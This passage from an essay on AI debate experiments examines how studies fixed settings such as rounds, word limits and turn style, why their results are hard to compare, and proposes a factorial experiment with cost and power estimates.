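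A larger experiment would be affordable. If Fleming's debates and consultancies ran for the usual three rounds, they contained 720 arguments, so each argument cost at most about 8 cents. At that price, 400 more three-round debates would cost about $200. Best-of-16 sampling would cost considerably more, because the debaters would write at least 16 candidates for every argument they kept. Training costs even more, and Kenton and colleagues made only one or two training runs for each word limit in 2026.

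Cost can explain why few of these settings have been tested on people, but not why experiments with model judges also kept them fixed. Some researchers clearly had the budget to vary them. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls in 2024. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from model judges in over 40 experiments. They varied the judge model, how they gave it prior beliefs, and the size and diversity of judging panels, but kept the rounds, turn style and word limit the same. They had chosen the limit of 100 words per turn to hold the attention of human readers, and they kept it for model judges, which don't have that difficulty.

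### Settings pass from one study to the next

Khan and colleagues chose three rounds partly to let a human judge comment twice and to prevent judges from stopping too early. Kenton and colleagues based their set-up and prompts on that study wherever they could, and kept three simultaneous rounds with 150 words per turn. But their judges were models that read a finished transcript. These judges could not comment during the debate or stop it early, so those two reasons for three rounds no longer applied.

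The researchers had good reason to copy the debate format, because they wanted to test whether the results on QuALITY extended to other tasks, and changing the format too would have made that harder.

However, Kenton and colleagues did not copy the doubled word limit that Khan and colleagues had given consultants. They limited both consultants and debaters to 150 words per turn, so their debates could contain 900 words of argument and their consultancies only 450, plus the judge's questions. They found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but some of that lead may come from the judge having more to read.

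They also replaced the word "quote" in the prompts with "passage", because models told to quote had often looked for dialogue and found none in articles without characters. A one-word change could therefore alter how much evidence the judge saw, and readers could not tell this from a list of rounds and word limits.

In 2026, Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous turns because the judge in their 2025 experiment had favoured the second speaker. That experiment is weak evidence about how people would judge factual debates, because its judge was a single model, its questions had no correct answer, and the first speaker chose which side to defend. Without sequential debates in the 2026 study, Carro and colleagues could not test whether its 507 human participants favoured the last speaker.

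Rahman and colleagues also built on earlier interactive debates. They say their two debaters argue simultaneously, but they also describe a strict order in which debater A speaks, then debater B, then the judge. If B reads A's new argument before writing, the debate is sequential and B gets an extra reply.

### Pilots change several things at once

Researchers usually settle on a format by running quick pilot experiments to find something that works. Khan and colleagues ran seven pilots in about five weeks before their final test with human judges. Some of these pilots used critique and refinement, in which another model criticises a draft argument and the debater rewrites it.

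| Pilot | Questions | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | starting point: GPT-4-32k debaters, one sample per turn, with and without human questions |
| 2 | 16 | GPT-4-Turbo debaters, best-of-4, no human questions |
| 3 | 16 | a prompt that encouraged more conflict |
| 4 | 16 | critique and refinement instead of best-of-4, no consultancies |
| 5 | 32 | best-of-4 again, a new rating model, new prompts, short and long arguments |
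| 6 | 16 | limits of 150 words for debaters and 300 for consultants, a new debater prompt, critique and refinement as well as best-of-4 |
| 7 | 16 | human questions in every session, best-of-16 consultants, a new consultant prompt |

Each pilot also used new questions, so any rise in accuracy from the first to the second could be due to the stronger model, the best-of-4 sampling or easier questions.

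The fifth pilot did include a controlled comparison, in which judges read arguments of either 80 to 110 words or 300 to 350 words, with the same questions and prompts. But in the next pilot, Khan and colleagues adopted a limit of 150 words, which was not one of the lengths they had compared.

They had also tested length with a model judge. In a small tournament, they asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, and the GPT-4-Turbo judge gave higher ratings to debaters who wrote more. This is a good reason for a strict limit, because otherwise a new prompt could seem better only because it produced longer arguments. The tournament measured persuasiveness, so it does not show which limit makes judges most accurate.

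### The format is rarely the question

Most of these researchers wanted to compare debate with consultancy, or to test different debaters or judges. Khan and colleagues tested 20 debaters built from four models. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared four judges on nine tasks. Rahman and colleagues asked whether debate helps people whose prior beliefs mislead them.

It makes sense to keep the format fixed when comparing stronger debaters with weaker ones, or debate with consultancy. If the stronger debaters had argued for five rounds and the weaker ones for three, nobody could tell whether a rise in accuracy came from strength or from rounds. Comparing debate with consultancy is also a better use of a small budget than testing formats, because the expected effect is larger. Human judges were about 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, while most tests of the format found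 changes of a few points or none.

Null results also give later researchers a reason to leave these settings fixed. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues reported as one of their main findings that changing the number of turns, the sampling or the judge's prompt had little effect. Later researchers could reasonably treat those settings as unimportant, even though the tests covered narrow ranges and used debaters that had not been trained to debate.

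Zargari Marandi makes the same complaint about multi-agent discussion, where he says the protocol is "typically held fixed while model-related factors vary". If a new system uses a new model and its own protocol, a better score could be due to either. He wants researchers to report and tune the protocol as an experimental variable. His own experiment varies the protocol but always uses the same three models, two of them very small, so it can't show whether the best protocol depends on the models.

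### Papers differ in several settings at once

Because each study fixes its own format, the results are hard to combine. Three of the studies with human judges compared debates between models with consultancy:

| | Khan and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 21 selected annotators | 68 people with strong prior beliefs | 507 people, one session each |
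| Questions | stories that the judge can't read | claims about COVID-19 | scientific and technological developments |
| Debaters | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Most argument in a debate | 900 words | — | 600 words |
| Accuracy with debate | 88% | 70.1% | 57.6% |
| Accuracy with consultancy | 78% | 60.0% | 48.8% |

Accuracy with debate ranges from 58% to 88% across the studies, but this isn't evidence that 900 words work better than 600, because the judges, questions and debaters differ too. Debate's lead over consultancy is more consistent, at 9 to 10 points in each study. The format may have little effect on that lead, or its effects may happen to cancel out. The similarity is also partly a coincidence. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who read debates had been right 41.3% of the time beforehand, and those who read consultancies 51.3%, so accuracy rose about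 19 points more with debate than with consultancy.

It is also hard to tell why two studies disagree when they differ in several settings. Khan and colleagues found that consultancy became more accurate with extra rounds, while Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant effect. Khan and colleagues used up to six rounds, gave consultants 300 words per turn and tested one reading task. Kenton and colleagues used at most three rounds, gave consultants 150 words per turn and averaged over several kinds of task, with different models. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

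### Testing one setting at a time misses combinations

An ablation changes one part of a set-up and leaves the rest at its default. Kenton and colleagues (2024) did this for six settings: the number of rounds, best-of-N sampling, example debates in the judge's prompt, step-by-step reasoning by the judge, turn style and answer order. With two values for each setting, this takes seven configurations (the default and six variations), while testing every combination would take 64.

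The shortcut works if the effects simply add up. Suppose instead that a strong judge can follow a long debate and a weak judge can't. These accuracies are invented:

| | 1 round | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | 70% | 60% |
| Strong judge | 78% | 78% |

An experimenter whose default is three rounds with the strong judge finds that cutting the debate to one round makes no difference, while switching to the weak judge lowers accuracy by 18 points. With one round, the weak judge is only 8 points behind, so an overseer who has to rely on it could gain 10 points by shortening the debate. Without testing the weak judge on one round, the experimenter would miss this and would probably conclude that the number of rounds doesn't matter and that weak judges do badly with debates.

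The effect of extra rounds or a rebuttal seems to depend on the judge. Extra rounds hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge but not GPT-4-Turbo. In training, a rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge but not the standard one.

Testing all 64 combinations would require only eight sets of debates, one for each combination of rounds, sampling and turn style. The other settings (example debates, step-by-step reasoning and the order of answers in a simultaneous debate) affect only the judging, so the same debates can be reused to test them.

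### A first experiment with combined settings

A workable first experiment would cross three settings: the number of rounds (one or three), the total length of the debate (900 or 1,800 words) and the strength of the judge (one weaker model and one stronger). Three rounds is the most common choice in the studies above, and a single simultaneous round allows no replies, so comparing the two shows whether replies help. Varying total length separates the effect of more exchanges from the effect of more text to read. Judge strength belongs in the experiment because the evidence suggests that it changes the effect of rounds.

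One or three rounds at each of two lengths gives four kinds of debate. A one-round debate has two arguments and a three-round debate has six, so 400 questions make 1,600 debates and 6,400 arguments. At Fleming's price of at most 8 cents per argument, the debates would cost around $530 without best-of-N sampling, plus somewhat more for the longer turns. Both judges would read every debate in both orders, which adds 6,400 verdicts.

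At an accuracy of about 75%, the 95% margin of error on the effect of rounds would be about four points for each judge. The margin on the difference between the two judges' effects would be about six points, or less if both tend to find the same debates difficult. So the experiment would detect a 10-point difference like the one in the invented example above, but it would probably miss a three-point difference.

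Everything else should stay the same across the four kinds of debate:

- The questions, the debater model and the sampling method.
- The prompts, apart from the stated length and number of rounds.
- The amount of verified quotation, for example 300 words per debate at either length, so that longer debates don't reveal more of the source.
- Simultaneous turns, so that each transcript can serve for both reading orders.
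- Whether the judges reason before answering.

Experimenters should add turn style next and test it with each number of rounds, because the second speaker gets one extra reply, which is the only reply in a one-round debate. They should assign answers and opening speakers at random instead of letting the first speaker choose a side.

Experimenters can run the model experiment first, then use human judges only for the two formats that differ most. A human experiment with 953 final judgements, as many as Khan and colleagues collected, would have about 475 for each format. At an accuracy of 88%, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points. Each person would see every question once, in a randomly chosen format, so that every question is judged in both formats.

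The write-up should give the value of every setting in the first table, including the ones the experimenter never meant to study. It should also describe what each debater has read before each turn, because the word "simultaneous" can leave this unclear. It should report the actual lengths of the debaters' turns alongside the word limits, because two debaters with the same instructions may not write the same amount. In Khan and colleagues' tests, Claude 2.1 sometimes exceeded the requested length by 70 words.

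Researchers should report accuracy separately for each judge and each reading order, with a margin of error on every difference, including nonsignificant ones. Readers can then tell whether a null result rules out a five-point effect or only a fifteen-point one. Researchers should also describe the pilot formats they dropped, with their results, in an appendix. If they publish the transcripts and the verdict on each question, others can have new judges read the same debates without paying to generate them again.
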